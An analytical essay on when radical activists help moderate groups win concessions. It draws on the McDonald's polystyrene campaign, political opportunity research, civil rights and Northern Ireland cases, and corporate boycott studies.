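# When radical pressure helps moderates: elites able to concede and partners they will accept

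## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Most social movements contain groups that want roughly the same change but disagree about how much of it to demand and how hard to push. The radical flank effect is the way a movement's radicals help or harm its moderates. Scholars have looked for it since the 1970s, mainly in the American civil rights, women's and labour movements, and they disagree about whether radicals usually help. One answer is that radicals help moderates only when the people under pressure are able to concede, would rather concede than resist, and have a moderate group to concede to.

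McDonald's decision to give up most of its foam packaging is a small example. In August 1987 the Citizen's Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, which advised local anti-pollution groups across the United States, began a campaign to make McDonald's stop using polystyrene packaging. In a witness statement for a later court case, Lipsett (1993) described more than 200 local actions that October and a drive in 1989 that left used boxes piled up in the headquarters mailroom. Lipsett had worked for the Clearinghouse, so this is a participant's account. In August 1990 McDonald's set up a joint task force on its waste with the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a Washington group of lawyers, scientists and economists, rather than with the Clearinghouse. On 1 November it announced that it would give up most of its foam.

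According to the Los Angeles Times article *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*, the task force's terms were that EDF took no payment, McDonald's could not use EDF's name in promotion, and the company did not have to promise to follow EDF's advice. Shortly before the announcement, McDonald's was still planning to extend foam recycling to every restaurant. EDF's staff opposed the plan in phone calls and meetings, and persuaded the company by arguing that paper would suit its operations equally well while cutting the bulk of its packaging by 90%.

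Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Multinational Monitor's *Degrading Environmentalism* (1990), an editorial sympathetic to the local groups, argued that the Clearinghouse's campaign was probably the cause and doubted that EDF had told McDonald's anything the company could not have worked out for itself. Environmental Defense Fund (2010) celebrated the same decision as the start of a twenty-year partnership. The case cannot settle how much the radicals contributed, because nobody knows what McDonald's would have done without the pickets. It still interests students of the effect because one group applied the pressure and another then got the deal.

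### The effect and its two directions

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation* to describe revolutionary women's groups that could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined "radical flank effect" and studied it systematically in the civil rights movement, in a 1984 article and a 1988 book. He later defined it, in the encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, as an interaction between radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement. The effect comes mostly from the third parties, such as donors, voters, officials and companies, who see both groups and change how they treat the moderates. The most important third party for the conditional claim is the target, meaning the company, government or official whose decision the movement is trying to change.

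A positive effect leaves the moderates better off. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) distinguishes two forms in disputes between activists and companies. In one, the radical's presence lets the moderate extract more from the company than it otherwise could. In the other, the radical's extremity makes the moderate more appealing to deal with. A company may find a moderate group more appealing without giving it anything more.

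Radicals can also harm a movement. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) lists harms identified in earlier research: radical acts may bring repression on everyone in the movement, scare off participants, discredit all opponents of the authorities, or alienate outsiders who might have lent support. Radicals can both help and harm the same campaign, and these effects can cancel out across many campaigns. Radicals can therefore matter a great deal in particular cases even if their average effect is near zero, and a conditional claim is an attempt to identify those cases.

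### What makes a group radical

Chenoweth and Schock found that researchers had been using "radical" in three ways:

- **Methods.** Direct action, such as a blockade, is more radical than lobbying or voting, and violent direct action is more radical than the nonviolent kind.
- **Extent of the change sought.** Replacing a government is a more radical demand than reforming it.
- **Rhetoric, ideology and compromise.** Violent language, an exclusive ideology or a refusal to settle makes a group more radical.

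A group can make radical demands while using moderate tactics, or the reverse. PauseAI, founded in 2023, calls for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, a very large demand to make of companies whose business is training them. But its methods are mild. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts that it holds small protests outside company offices and that its American branch stresses nonviolence and obeying the law. The guide contrasts it with Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Whether PauseAI counts as radical may therefore depend on whether groups are sorted by demand or by tactics.

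In an article in *Acta Sociologica*, Freeman (1975) wrote that the terms "reformist" and "radical" were convenient but not useful for describing the women's movement. Some groups called reformist had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while groups called radical mostly did educational work. She thought organisation separated the movement's two branches. One consisted of formal national bodies with officers and bylaws, and the other was a loose network of small groups of five to thirty women.

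Whether a group counts as radical or moderate also depends on who is judging it and which other groups are active. Haines ties the label to how legitimate outside audiences think a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics are. In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, Morgan (1990) notes that white Americans had once regarded the NAACP, the country's best-known civil rights organisation, as radical, but that it came to look moderate as more militant groups appeared. Greenpeace has been the radical group in one campaign and the moderate one in another. It exposed an experimental McDonald's incinerator near Chicago to neighbours, who forced its closure. Years later, the office-supply chain Staples chose Greenpeace to help monitor a paper supplier's forest pledge, while the more confrontational Rainforest Action Network protested at Staples stores.

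The sense of "radical" matters to the conditional claim because each sense affects a different part of the target's decision. A group's methods largely determine how much damage the target suffers while it holds out. The size of the demand determines what the target would lose by giving in. A refusal to compromise affects whether giving in would bring any relief from the pressure. The Clearinghouse was radical mainly in refusing to compromise, as it turned down each halfway measure that McDonald's offered. Its boycott and mail-back drive were fairly tame, and EDF too had long favoured paper over foam. Chenoweth and Schock confined their test to armed groups, so their results apply only weakly to a lawful organisation with a big demand.

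### The four premises

The claim breaks into four premises, each with a short name:

1. **Capacity.** The target can concede: it has the authority and resources to grant the demand and would survive granting it.
2. **Willingness.** The target would rather grant the demand than bear the pressure.
3. **Partner.** There is a moderate partner, a group that shares some of the radicals' aims and with which the target will deal.
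4. **Relief.** Conceding to that partner reduces the pressure on the target.

Elite receptivity consists of capacity and willingness. The claim has the form "only when" rather than "whenever", so a case in which all four premises hold and the moderates still gain nothing does not refute it. Refuting it would take a case in which the moderates gain because of the radicals even though a supposedly necessary premise fails.

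Capacity is necessary for a change in policy, almost by definition. Any target that gave way was evidently able to, so the premise is informative only if observers judge capacity beforehand, from the target's legal powers, finances and contracts. A target that seemed unable to grant a demand on those grounds, but granted it anyway, would be evidence against the premise. McDonald's bought its boxes from suppliers and could buy different ones. The foam manufacturers could not give up foam so easily. By Lipsett's account, McDonald's alone made up a tenth or more of most big producers' business, and several threatened lay-offs when it left. The Clearinghouse had deliberately looked for a conspicuous target that was vulnerable to public pressure. Sensible campaigners do this, so well-known victories probably over-represent targets that were able to concede in the first place.

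Willingness is necessary when the target makes a concession itself, but not when a court or legislature imposes it. Willingness must also be judged from evidence other than the concession, because the fact that a target conceded doesn't independently show what it preferred before. The strongest evidence against this premise would be a case where radicals helped moderates win gains from a target that was suppressing the movement. *Waves of Contention*, a study of the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, examined roughly this situation and found no positive effect from radicals before or at the peak of a protest wave when state repression was significant. That fits the premise, though three movements in one country are weak evidence for a general rule.

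The claim also makes an acceptable partner a necessary condition, which seems too strong if read strictly. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the bank Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup responded by joining three other banks to write the Equator Principles, a set of standards for such lending that 80 banks had adopted a decade later. In Baron and colleagues' account, no moderate group acted as an intermediary, though moderate environmentalists presumably welcomed the result. A partner is necessary if the moderates themselves are to gain recognition, a place in negotiations or a say in the terms. For winning the policy itself, a partner seems helpful but not necessary, and a series of cases like Citigroup's would show that campaigns can often succeed without one.

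A partner can also be too easy to please. Lipsett reports that the Clearinghouse urged its supporters to telephone EDF with their objections to the task force. He believes these calls, along with dissent among EDF's staff and board, made EDF take a firmer position. If he is right, the radicals were pressing the moderates as well as the company, and McDonald's found EDF less accommodating than it had hoped.

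Relief means a drop in the total pressure on the target, so a deal can bring relief even if the radicals continue. PETA, the animal rights organisation, worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years. Baron and colleagues observe that this shielded the company from public disapproval but not from the Animal Rights Militia, which attacked two of its California restaurants in 2004. The target decides whether to make a deal based on the relief it expects at the time, and the relief it actually gets affects whether it will want another.

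The foam campaign doesn't fit this premise neatly. In August 1987 McDonald's joined foam makers in promising to stop using CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. EDF and two other national groups called this a victory. The local groups, who were worried about the dump near their homes, did not accept it, and the 200 actions followed within weeks. McDonald's had satisfied the moderates without getting relief, yet it later offered recycling and eventually dropped foam altogether. It is therefore probably best to treat relief as helpful for a single concession and closer to necessary for a lasting settlement. A target that kept conceding to moderates while expecting no relief would count against even that weaker version. McDonald's may not have been such a target, because it could have concluded in 1987 that its offer had been too small and expected a larger one to work better.

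Formal work supports this premise less than it might appear to. Baron and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people played the roles of two firms, a cooperative privacy group, and a confrontational group that threatened to hack the firms. The firms offered the cooperative group more when the threatened harm was greater, which is evidence that they were willing to concede. But the rules guaranteed that whichever firm won the cooperative group's endorsement would not be attacked, so the players, unlike real companies, never had to judge whether a deal with moderates would hold off the radicals.

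### Three kinds of gain

"Helping moderates" can mean that they receive more money or public support, gain access to decision-makers, or see policy change in the direction they want. Studies often combine these outcomes. Haines counted as positive effects both a rise in moderate organisations' outside income and the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, which addressed old demands of the moderate groups. Morgan noted that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Chenoweth and Schock object that funding and attention are means to an end, and that a movement can gain both while its chances of eventual success get worse.

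How success is measured does seem to affect the result. Chenoweth and Schock asked whether unarmed campaigns achieved their stated goal of removing a government or winning independence, and found no overall benefit from armed groups operating at the same time. They also cite William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945, in which the presence of a more militant organisation did not make less militant ones with the same interests more likely to succeed. The comparison with Haines is imperfect, because the kinds of radical and the sizes of the demands differ as well as the measure of success. Still, findings about income do not establish effects on policy.

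The four premises do not apply equally to all three gains. A donor alarmed by militants can give to a moderate group even if the target is unable to concede, so evidence about donations does not test the target's capacity or willingness to concede. Access requires a target that is willing to talk, which is a much smaller commitment than being willing to change. EDF had access in August 1990, when McDonald's had promised nothing. The Washington Post ran the headline "The Greening of McDonald's" the next day, and Multinational Monitor complained that EDF had given the company free publicity and undercut the local campaign. If McDonald's had kept its foam packaging, this would have been co-optation, in which a group receives recognition or access without the change it asked for.

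Policy change is the outcome that tests capacity and willingness, and fewer studies trace radicals' influence that far. McCammon, Bergner and Arch, in *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), traced it in the Texas women's movement between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, when organised women were seeking an Equal Legal Rights Amendment. They found that conflict inside the movement helped because moderates could publicly distance themselves from the radicals, which gave them openings with the politicians whose votes they needed.

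## Openness, elite divisions and influential allies

Scholars of protest were studying something close to elite receptivity before the radical flank effect had a name. They called it political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system that make protest more or less likely to succeed. On this view, a group's results depend on these features as well as on its own members and money. Much of the research, though, is about when people protest rather than when targets give way. Amenta (2010) points out that work on movements' political consequences started late and at first borrowed its hypotheses from work on mobilisation. Those hypotheses need checking, because a city hall that attracts many protests may still grant very little.

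### Protest in partly open cities

Researchers usually trace the idea to *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger 1972), a working paper that became a journal article the next year. Eisinger compared two explanations of why some cities have more protest than others. If protest comes from frustration, it should be most common where excluded groups have the least access to government. If it comes from impatience, it should peak in cities that mix open and closed features, where people can see that officials might respond but find them slow. Protest would be futile or dangerous in very closed cities and unnecessary in very open ones.

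Eisinger studied 43 cities with between 100,000 and a million residents. His assistants read a local newspaper for each city from May to October 1968, and he recorded 120 protests against local government. Eleven of the 17 cities with mayor-council government had three or more protests, compared with eight of the 26 run by appointed managers. Mayor-council government is considered more open because mayors need votes. Black residents also protested more where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common in cities with high crime, which Eisinger took as a sign of weak government, and in cities where few people held managerial jobs, which he took as a sign of concentrated power. Because protest was associated with both open and closed features, he favoured the second explanation.

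The evidence for a peak in the middle is fairly thin. Most of the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5, and three features of the form of government together explained 17% of the variation. Correlation coefficients measure straight-line relationships, so only a plot of the 43 cities by type of government could show a peak directly. Eisinger was more confident that protest did not cluster in the most closed cities, and he called the rest of the findings "moderately suggestive".

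In his data, the officials targeted met or spoke to the protesters in 58% of cases but made concessions in only 15%. They refused in 54% and put off a decision in 24%. Newspaper reports would miss a concession that came months later, so 15% may be too low. Still, the gap is large enough to support treating access and policy change as separate outcomes, as with EDF's seat on the McDonald's task force.

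Eisinger left riots out of his count, citing studies in which the size of a city's black population predicted riots but local politics did not. Lieske, in *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities*, examined 334 disorders in 119 cities between 1967 and 1969 and found some support for a link with closed and unresponsive government, as well as a link with social disorganisation. Research on Italy is also divided. In *Opportunity for Whom?*, Ramos (2008) contrasts Donatella della Porta's finding that tactics grew more radical as opportunities closed with Sidney Tarrow's work connecting widespread mobilisation with better access, divided elites and available allies.

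The two Italian findings may be compatible, since one concerns how radical protesters become and the other how many people take part. If both are right, a positive radical flank effect is hard to achieve, because closed systems produce more radicals but are less likely to make concessions than open ones. Partly open systems would then be the most likely to have both angry radicals and officials who can deal with moderates. None of these studies tested that directly.

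### Listening without being able to deliver

Openness covers only the way demands get into a political system. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) added a second dimension, the state's ability to carry out a policy once it has chosen one. He applied the pair to movements against nuclear power in four countries with similar aims and very different institutions. His scheme predicts a different result for each combination:

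| Country | Open to new demands | Able to carry out policy | Expected result for the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Better access and substantial policy change |
| United States | Yes | No | Better access, but policy tends towards deadlock |
| France | No | Yes | Little access and limited reform, led by the elite |
| West Germany | No | No | Little access, deadlock and very little new policy |

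The American row matters most for the conditional claim. Officials there gave the movement hearings and procedural rights, but power was so divided among agencies, courts and levels of government that no one could settle the policy. France's central government could have changed course, but protesters had few ways to make it want to. In terms of the four premises, American officials were short of capacity and French officials were short of willingness. Kitschelt complained in another essay that research on how governments implement policy had too often ignored the link with how demands reach them.

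Eisinger had noticed the same problem in cities. He argued that trying to influence a powerless government is futile, so he counted a powerless city government as closed even when its leaders were sympathetic. Kitschelt's separation of openness from the capacity to act seems better, because the two problems call for different responses. A group facing an unsympathetic but effective government needs more pressure or better arguments. If the government is sympathetic but weak, more pressure on the same people will achieve little, and the group needs a different or additional target.

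How much a weak state matters depends on what the movement wants. Opponents of nuclear power mostly wanted governments to stop building plants, which deadlock can achieve without anybody conceding. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, German activists used the courts, the federal system and nuclear waste laws to delay the expansion of nuclear power, and Swiss groups used the country's tradition of direct democracy. A movement that wants a government to create something, such as a pension or a regulator, gains nothing from deadlock. *A Boolean Analysis of Movement Impact on Nuclear Energy Policy* (2010) notes that few researchers had considered that movements may prevent a change in policy, which leaves no new law to count as evidence of their influence.

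Stopping something through deadlock is also less secure than winning a decision. Divided power, independent courts and organised opponents slowed American nuclear power and made it hard for the government to give the industry a promise it could rely on. The same conditions would also make it hard for the government to give a reliable promise to the industry's opponents.

Kitschelt treated West Germany as closed, whereas Resources grouped it with Sweden and Switzerland as a country whose official channels let the public influence policy. A researcher can reasonably count courts that hear citizens' lawsuits either as a way in for protesters or as an obstacle to the government. Because the comparison covers only four countries, reclassifying one of them changes the pattern.

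Larger comparisons support the general idea but don't confirm the details. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied anti-nuclear movements in 18 industrialised countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Public opinion, conflict among elites, political institutions and the viability of the movement's goals all shaped the results, and different opportunities mattered for different goals. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison that reuses Kitschelt's measure of openness, concludes that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to produce anti-nuclear policy.

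### Divided elites

By 1996 so many definitions of political opportunity were in use that the sociologist Doug McAdam tried to reduce them to four dimensions. Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, reproduce his list:

1. how open or closed the formal political system is;
2. how stable the alignments among elites are;
3. whether the movement has allies within the elite;
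4. the state's capacity and propensity for repression.

McAdam's list omits the ability to carry out policy. That is defensible in a list meant to explain why movements arise, but it makes the list an incomplete guide to whether they win. Dieter Rucht, writing in the same volume, added this ability as a further dimension.

McAdam's second and third items are connected. Nobody inside a united target gains by breaking ranks to help outsiders, but when its leaders are competing for votes, office or budgets, the weaker side can use a protest movement's demand to win supporters, embarrass its rivals or get its own preferred policy adopted. That side will usually prefer to be seen with moderates, because openly associating with radicals would lose it support elsewhere. Radicals can still help by keeping the issue prominent enough to be worth fighting over. Eisinger drew on a version of this argument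 by Michael Lipsky, who thought that protest by people with little power works mainly by bringing in third parties whose opinion the target cares about.

Sweden shows both how an influential ally can help a movement and how limited that help can be. The Centre Party campaigned against nuclear power in the 1976 election, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in a coalition with two parties that supported nuclear power. The anti-nuclear movement now had the most powerful ally available, but Fälldin could not govern without his partners, and the coalition broke up over nuclear power in 1978. Kitschelt classifies Sweden as a state able to carry out its decisions, so this capacity can evidently differ a good deal between governments under the same institutions.

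Whether a split among elites helps moderates seems to depend on who controls the decision. If the sympathetic faction can act alone, or can win enough support to take over, moderates can win a concession. If each faction can block the other, the result is deadlock, which helps movements trying to prevent a change but hinders those seeking one. Counting elite division as favourable in every case ignores this difference.

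Powerful allies can also weaken the groups they support. Goodwin and Jasper quote the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi, who says that such allies provide resources but can reduce an organisation's independence and threaten its stability in the long run. Regular access to officials can similarly alienate some of the group's own followers. This is a serious problem for a moderate group with a radical flank, because the members it alienates can join the radicals instead.

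### Protest and allies together

A more direct way to study concessions is to compare the results of similar protests in different political settings. Edwin Amenta and his colleagues' political mediation theory holds that the effect of a movement's size and tactics depends on the political context and the kind of influence the movement seeks. When a sympathetic party governs and capable officials run the relevant agency, a movement may succeed just by showing that many people care. Without those conditions, it needs more forceful methods, such as campaigning to unseat legislators, and may still fail.

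Their main case is the Townsend Plan, an organisation founded in California in 1934 that wanted the American government to pay $200 a month to everyone over sixty. Two million older people joined its clubs. It never won that pension, and many historians have blamed its leaders for wasting their influence by challenging President Roosevelt. Amenta's *When Movements Matter* argues that the pension movement was nonetheless the political force behind old-age policy when that policy was taking shape.

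Much of that policy was Old Age Assistance, which Congress created in the Social Security Act of 1935. Amenta and Elliott describe it as a programme in which federal money matched state spending. Every state had joined by 1937, and many passed generous pensions. Old Age Assistance remained larger than what Americans now call Social Security until the 1950s.

The states make a good test because they shared a national movement and a federal law but had different parties and administrations. *Age for Leisure?*, a 2005 article by Amenta, Caren and Olasky, used state data on Old Age Assistance from the 1930s and 1940s and a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. It also controlled for public opinion. Otherwise, higher pensions in states where the movement was stronger might only mean that legislators were following voters who liked pensions. The results supported the theory, although its own proponents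 ran the test.

The Townsend story resembles a positive radical flank effect in that an organisation failed to win a very large demand, while a smaller programme with official backing grew. But the pressure came from a lawful mass organisation, and no moderate group had to negotiate on its behalf. A government that already has a more modest policy may be able to expand it without an outside partner.

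Snow and Cress (2000) studied a much weaker constituency, comparing 15 campaigns by organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. They used fieldwork and looked for combinations of conditions shared by successful cases. The conditions covered each group's organisation, tactics, political setting, and explanation of the problem and its remedy. Several combinations led to success, and a durable organisation and a clear explanation were important in most of the successes. Whether disruptive tactics helped depended on the political setting, including whether the group had allies in city government.

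That last finding matters for any claim that something works "only when" a condition holds. If groups can succeed by several routes, a condition is necessary only if every route includes it, and an ally or a sympathetic agency may be essential on one route but not on another. Fifteen cases can't establish which conditions belong to every route, because many possible combinations of conditions never occurred. The homeless and pension studies both found that the effect of pressure varies with who is in government, but neither isolated the effect of radicals on moderates.

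### Opportunities found after the fact

Critics of this literature argue that its central concept can be fitted to any outcome, because a researcher can look back after a movement wins, find something that helped, and call it the opportunity. William Gamson and David Meyer, both sympathetic to the approach, warned in 1996 that the concept was coming to include every feature of a movement's surroundings: "Used to explain so much, it may ultimately explain nothing at all." They then offered a broad definition themselves, and McAdam remarked that they might be adding to the problem.

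Goodwin and Jasper argued that the claim that movements need opportunities is true by definition if "opportunity" means anything that lets people act together, and often wrong if it means a short list such as McAdam's. Other contributors to the volume that contained McAdam's list had to add factors such as the legitimacy of the state and the international environment to explain their own cases. McAdam conceded that the American gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of 1969, just as opportunities seemed to be shrinking because Richard Nixon had recently become president. In Central America, indiscriminate state violence at first brought more people into opposition.

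These counterexamples are about how movements arise, so they do not show that movements win concessions from unreceptive targets. But the same circularity affects explanations of concessions, so researchers have to judge a target's capacity and willingness to concede from evidence other than the concession itself.

One reply is to use a fixed list of opportunities and count the episodes that lack any of them. *Are Protestors Opportunists?* does this in its appendix, which codes fifty episodes of contention for four opportunities. Among three kinds of revolt during the French Revolution, only the peasants' revolts against their lords had all four, and food revolts had two. The list can therefore turn out to be wrong. A sample made up entirely of protests can also test whether opportunities are necessary, though not whether they are sufficient. The remaining weakness is that the analysts scored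 each episode knowing how it had turned out.

Meyer and Minkoff (2004) defend the theory as a potential way to make predictions across time and across countries, which requires researchers to specify indicators before looking at results. Goodwin and Jasper allow that the concept works better when confined to the most stable parts of a political system, such as constitutions and electoral rules. But stable features can explain why France differs from Sweden, not why a government gives way in one year and not in another. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, would rather replace opportunity structures with "relational fields", arguing that protest is often one of several tools for people already active in politics. That describes the politics of divided elites well, but it gives researchers more relationships to measure, and so more room to explain results in hindsight.

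The objection probably defeats any single theory of when all movements arise. It is less damaging to a narrower claim about concessions, provided that researchers measure receptivity before the outcome is known. Goodwin and Jasper criticize McAdam's fourth dimension for merging a state's ability to repress with its decision to do so. They point out that the American government has far more repressive capacity than it had a century ago but is less likely to send troops to massacre strikers. Measures of receptivity should likewise start by separating the ability to concede from the decision to do so.

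To assess a target's capacity to concede, a researcher could record its legal powers, its finances, how many other bodies could veto the demand, and whether it has carried out comparable decisions before. Evidence of willingness would include earlier votes and statements, responses to similar demands, how far the people in charge depend on sympathetic voters or customers, and estimates of what they would lose by conceding and by resisting. The researcher should count divisions only if they were visible before the campaign, and should note which faction controlled the decision. The sample would have to include failed campaigns, and ideally the people scoring the cases would not know which campaigns had failed.

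Eisinger came closer to this than many later researchers, because a city's form of government was in place well before the protests he counted. He also used the share of police officers from racial minorities as a sign that a city had responded to its residents, but reliable figures went back only to 1969, the year after the protests. A city that hired black officers because of the 1968 demonstrations would have appeared in his data to have been responsive all along.

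## The cost of conceding and the cost of resisting

Predicting whether a target will concede requires estimating what it would lose by conceding and by resisting. The political scientist Joseph Luders developed a theory of this choice from the American civil rights movement, first in a 2006 article on Southern businesses and then in a book, *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*. In the preface, Luders (2010) compares the target to a mugging victim told to hand over his money or lose his life. The victim is coerced but still chooses the smaller loss. His choice also depends on whether he expects bystanders to help, and they weigh the risk of stepping in.

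Concession cost is what the target loses by granting a demand, and Luders includes anticipated losses. Disruption cost is what the target loses while the movement keeps up its pressure, including losses imposed by others, such as customers or a national government. A shop might measure these losses in sales, and a mayor in votes. The same boycott can ruin one business and barely affect another.

A target can dislike a demand and still prefer granting it to fighting, because the costs of conceding and resisting are separate from approval or disapproval. Luders accepts that most white Southerners preferred segregation, but argues that few gained much from segregated schools and restaurants or from keeping black citizens from voting. Most would therefore have lost little by conceding. Violence was common in the segregationist strongholds of Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, but in most places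 white residents did not organise lasting resistance.

### Four types of target

Luders combines high and low values of the two costs to get four types. The last column gives a plausible Southern example of each.

| Type | Disruption cost | Concession cost | Expected response | Southern example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodator | High | Low | Concedes | Owners of the downtown lunch counters in Greensboro |
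| Resister | Low | High | Holds out firmly | Officials in Greenwood, Mississippi, facing a voter registration drive |
| Vacillator | High | High | Switches between token concessions, negotiation and repression | School authorities in New Orleans |
| Conformer | Low | Low | Follows local custom | A lunch counter in a city that had no sit-ins |

A target's type depends on the demand and can change during a campaign. The Greensboro owners resisted sit-ins for several months before they ended segregated seating. Wright's *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* explains that such businesses held out because they believed black customers at the counter would drive away white customers with more money to spend. National chains accepted local agreements only after long and heavy losses from sit-ins and boycotts, and most then found the white reaction much milder than they had feared. So the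 owners had overestimated the cost of conceding, and they acted on that estimate. Someone who knew the true cost would have expected them to concede much sooner.

The school cases show that a target's type does not indicate how much it will change. Activists won desegregation of Atlanta's public schools fairly easily, while in New Orleans white opponents mobilised and the struggle dragged on, but Luders reports that both cities made only token changes. The results of voter registration drives differed more. Drives in Atlanta added many black voters to the rolls, while similar drives in Greenwood failed completely. The demand was the same, so the difference must lie in the targets, the third parties or the pressure activists could apply.

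Luders chose his local cases to cover different combinations of cost and different kinds of target. He acknowledges that case studies are a poor way to learn how general a pattern is. Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews offer a broader test in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (2015), using data on the 1960 sit-ins across 334 Southern cities. Sit-ins made a city's lunch counters much more likely to desegregate. Desegregation was also more likely where opposition was weak, which suggests a low concession cost, and where black residents had economic leverage, which suggests a high disruption cost.

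They also found that desegregation in one city made it more likely in cities nearby. This fits conformers responding as local custom began to change, but it also fits owners fearing that they would be the next target.

### A test in Northern Ireland

Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* applies the theory to the Northern Irish civil rights campaign of 1968, using cabinet minutes and letters that show what ministers thought they stood to lose. The campaign's demands included fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections. At the time, the local vote depended on paying property rates, and companies had votes too.

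On 5 October 1968, police attacked a civil rights march in Derry with batons in front of Irish television cameras. Much of the disruption cost then came from London, where Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, threatened to cut off Northern Ireland's funding and to impose universal suffrage if its government refused to grant it. The concession cost was also high because Northern Ireland's ministers expected universal suffrage to provoke loyalist violence, lose them Protestant votes and enfranchise Catholics who opposed them.

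The theory predicts that a government in this position will vacillate, and most of the cabinet did. The government banned civil rights marches in Derry for a month. On 22 November it announced a plan covering housing, a complaints ombudsman and the end of the company vote, but not universal suffrage. The main moderate group, the Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association, responded with a truce, while the more radical students of People's Democracy planned another march. The government had gained some relief by conceding the demands that were easier to grant.

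William Craig, the home affairs minister, does not fit Luders's account. Turner and De Fazio think the costs he faced should have made him vacillate like his colleagues, but he opposed the movement throughout, lost his post over it and kept opposing it for decades. They conclude that Luders underrates ideology and emotion. They also allow that Craig may have calculated that a reputation for defiance would win him a loyalist following, as it eventually did.

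Because both readings are possible, the theory can be fitted to outcomes after the fact as easily as political opportunity structure can, unless researchers estimate the costs of conceding and resisting beforehand from documents like those Turner and De Fazio used.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

A target that refuses a demand will often say that it has no choice. It has good reason to exaggerate, because people blame it less for what it cannot help and campaigners may go and bother somebody else. *Trouble in Store*, a study of protest and corporate decisions, complains that most research treats activists as strategists and their targets as inert. Anyone assessing a target's capacity to concede should assume that it is a strategist too, and should look for evidence that does not depend on its word. Several questions help:

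- Does the target take the same step when it suits its own interests? Southern stores sold goods to black shoppers at their other counters while refusing them seats at lunch. They were evidently able to serve black customers, and what stopped them was the expected loss of white ones. The Northern Irish government, likewise, proposed abolishing the company vote within seven weeks of the Derry march, while Craig was saying that the wider franchise must wait for a review of local government lasting up to three years.
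- Do the people who would carry out the concession agree that it is impossible? Craig justified restrictions on marches by the risk of disorder. The police had at first recommended letting the November march in Derry follow its full route, and their chief inspector later reminded Craig in writing that they had not advised a ban.
- Does the stated reason hold up when someone takes it seriously? Craig suggested that councils might lose their important functions and keep only services such as refuse collection, in which case a ratepayers' franchise would be fair. Alice Bacon, a British minister, replied that if councils did so little there could be no objection to letting everybody vote for them.
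- Have similar targets granted the demand and survived? Each chain that desegregated without losing its white customers made it harder for the next to say that it could not.
- If the target says that it cannot act alone, does it support a rule that would bind its competitors as well? A restaurant afraid of losing white customers to segregated rivals should have welcomed a law desegregating all of them. According to Wright, many chains dropped their opposition to such a law only after local agreements had spread. Their earlier opposition suggests that competition was not the only thing holding them back.

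None of these signs is decisive. A company may be able to afford a concession once but not every year, and a rival that survived making the same concession may have had more money. Targets can also make themselves unable to concede, for example by signing a long contract just before a campaign begins, so a judgement about capacity needs to include a date.

Whether a leader would politically survive conceding is the hardest part to judge. Terence O'Neill, Northern Ireland's prime minister, had the legal power to propose universal suffrage but reason to fear that his party would remove him, and he resigned a few months after announcing his limited plan. A government may still be able to grant a demand that would end its leader's career. If a successor could grant it, the campaign may do better to wait for one or help bring one to power. If any successor would fall for the same reason, the government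 as a whole lacks the capacity to concede.

### Evidence on companies

There are more cases to count among companies than among governments. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, using the theory that Amenta and his colleagues had developed for governments. Companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and attention had a larger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by damaging reputations.

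*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) separated two kinds of disruption: market disruption, measured by the fall in a company's share price, and mediated disruption, measured by the amount of national media coverage. Campaigners had more control over coverage. Demonstrations, celebrity support and a formal organisation all increased coverage but did not affect the share price. Large companies were vulnerable to both kinds. Spare resources protected a company's share price. A good reputation also protected it at first, but attracted more coverage.

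According to the Kellogg School of Management, King's employer, the later study covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about 25% of the boycotts won a concession. In boycotts that lasted, the company's share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. The 25% is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the sample excluded any that no national newspaper covered.

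These findings are much more informative about disruption cost than about concession cost. Some of the concessions also cost companies little money. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew it and announced plans to spend 35% more with minority businesses. Neither step threatened its car business. Companies can also try to relieve pressure without changing anything, as Burger King did in 1990 when a Christian group objected to the television programmes it sponsored. It took out newspaper advertisements defending its support for traditional values. Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research reports that King has suggested companies may do better to wait until public attention moves on. A company's response depends on the total pressure it expects over the whole campaign, and a week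 of loud protest may add little to that total.

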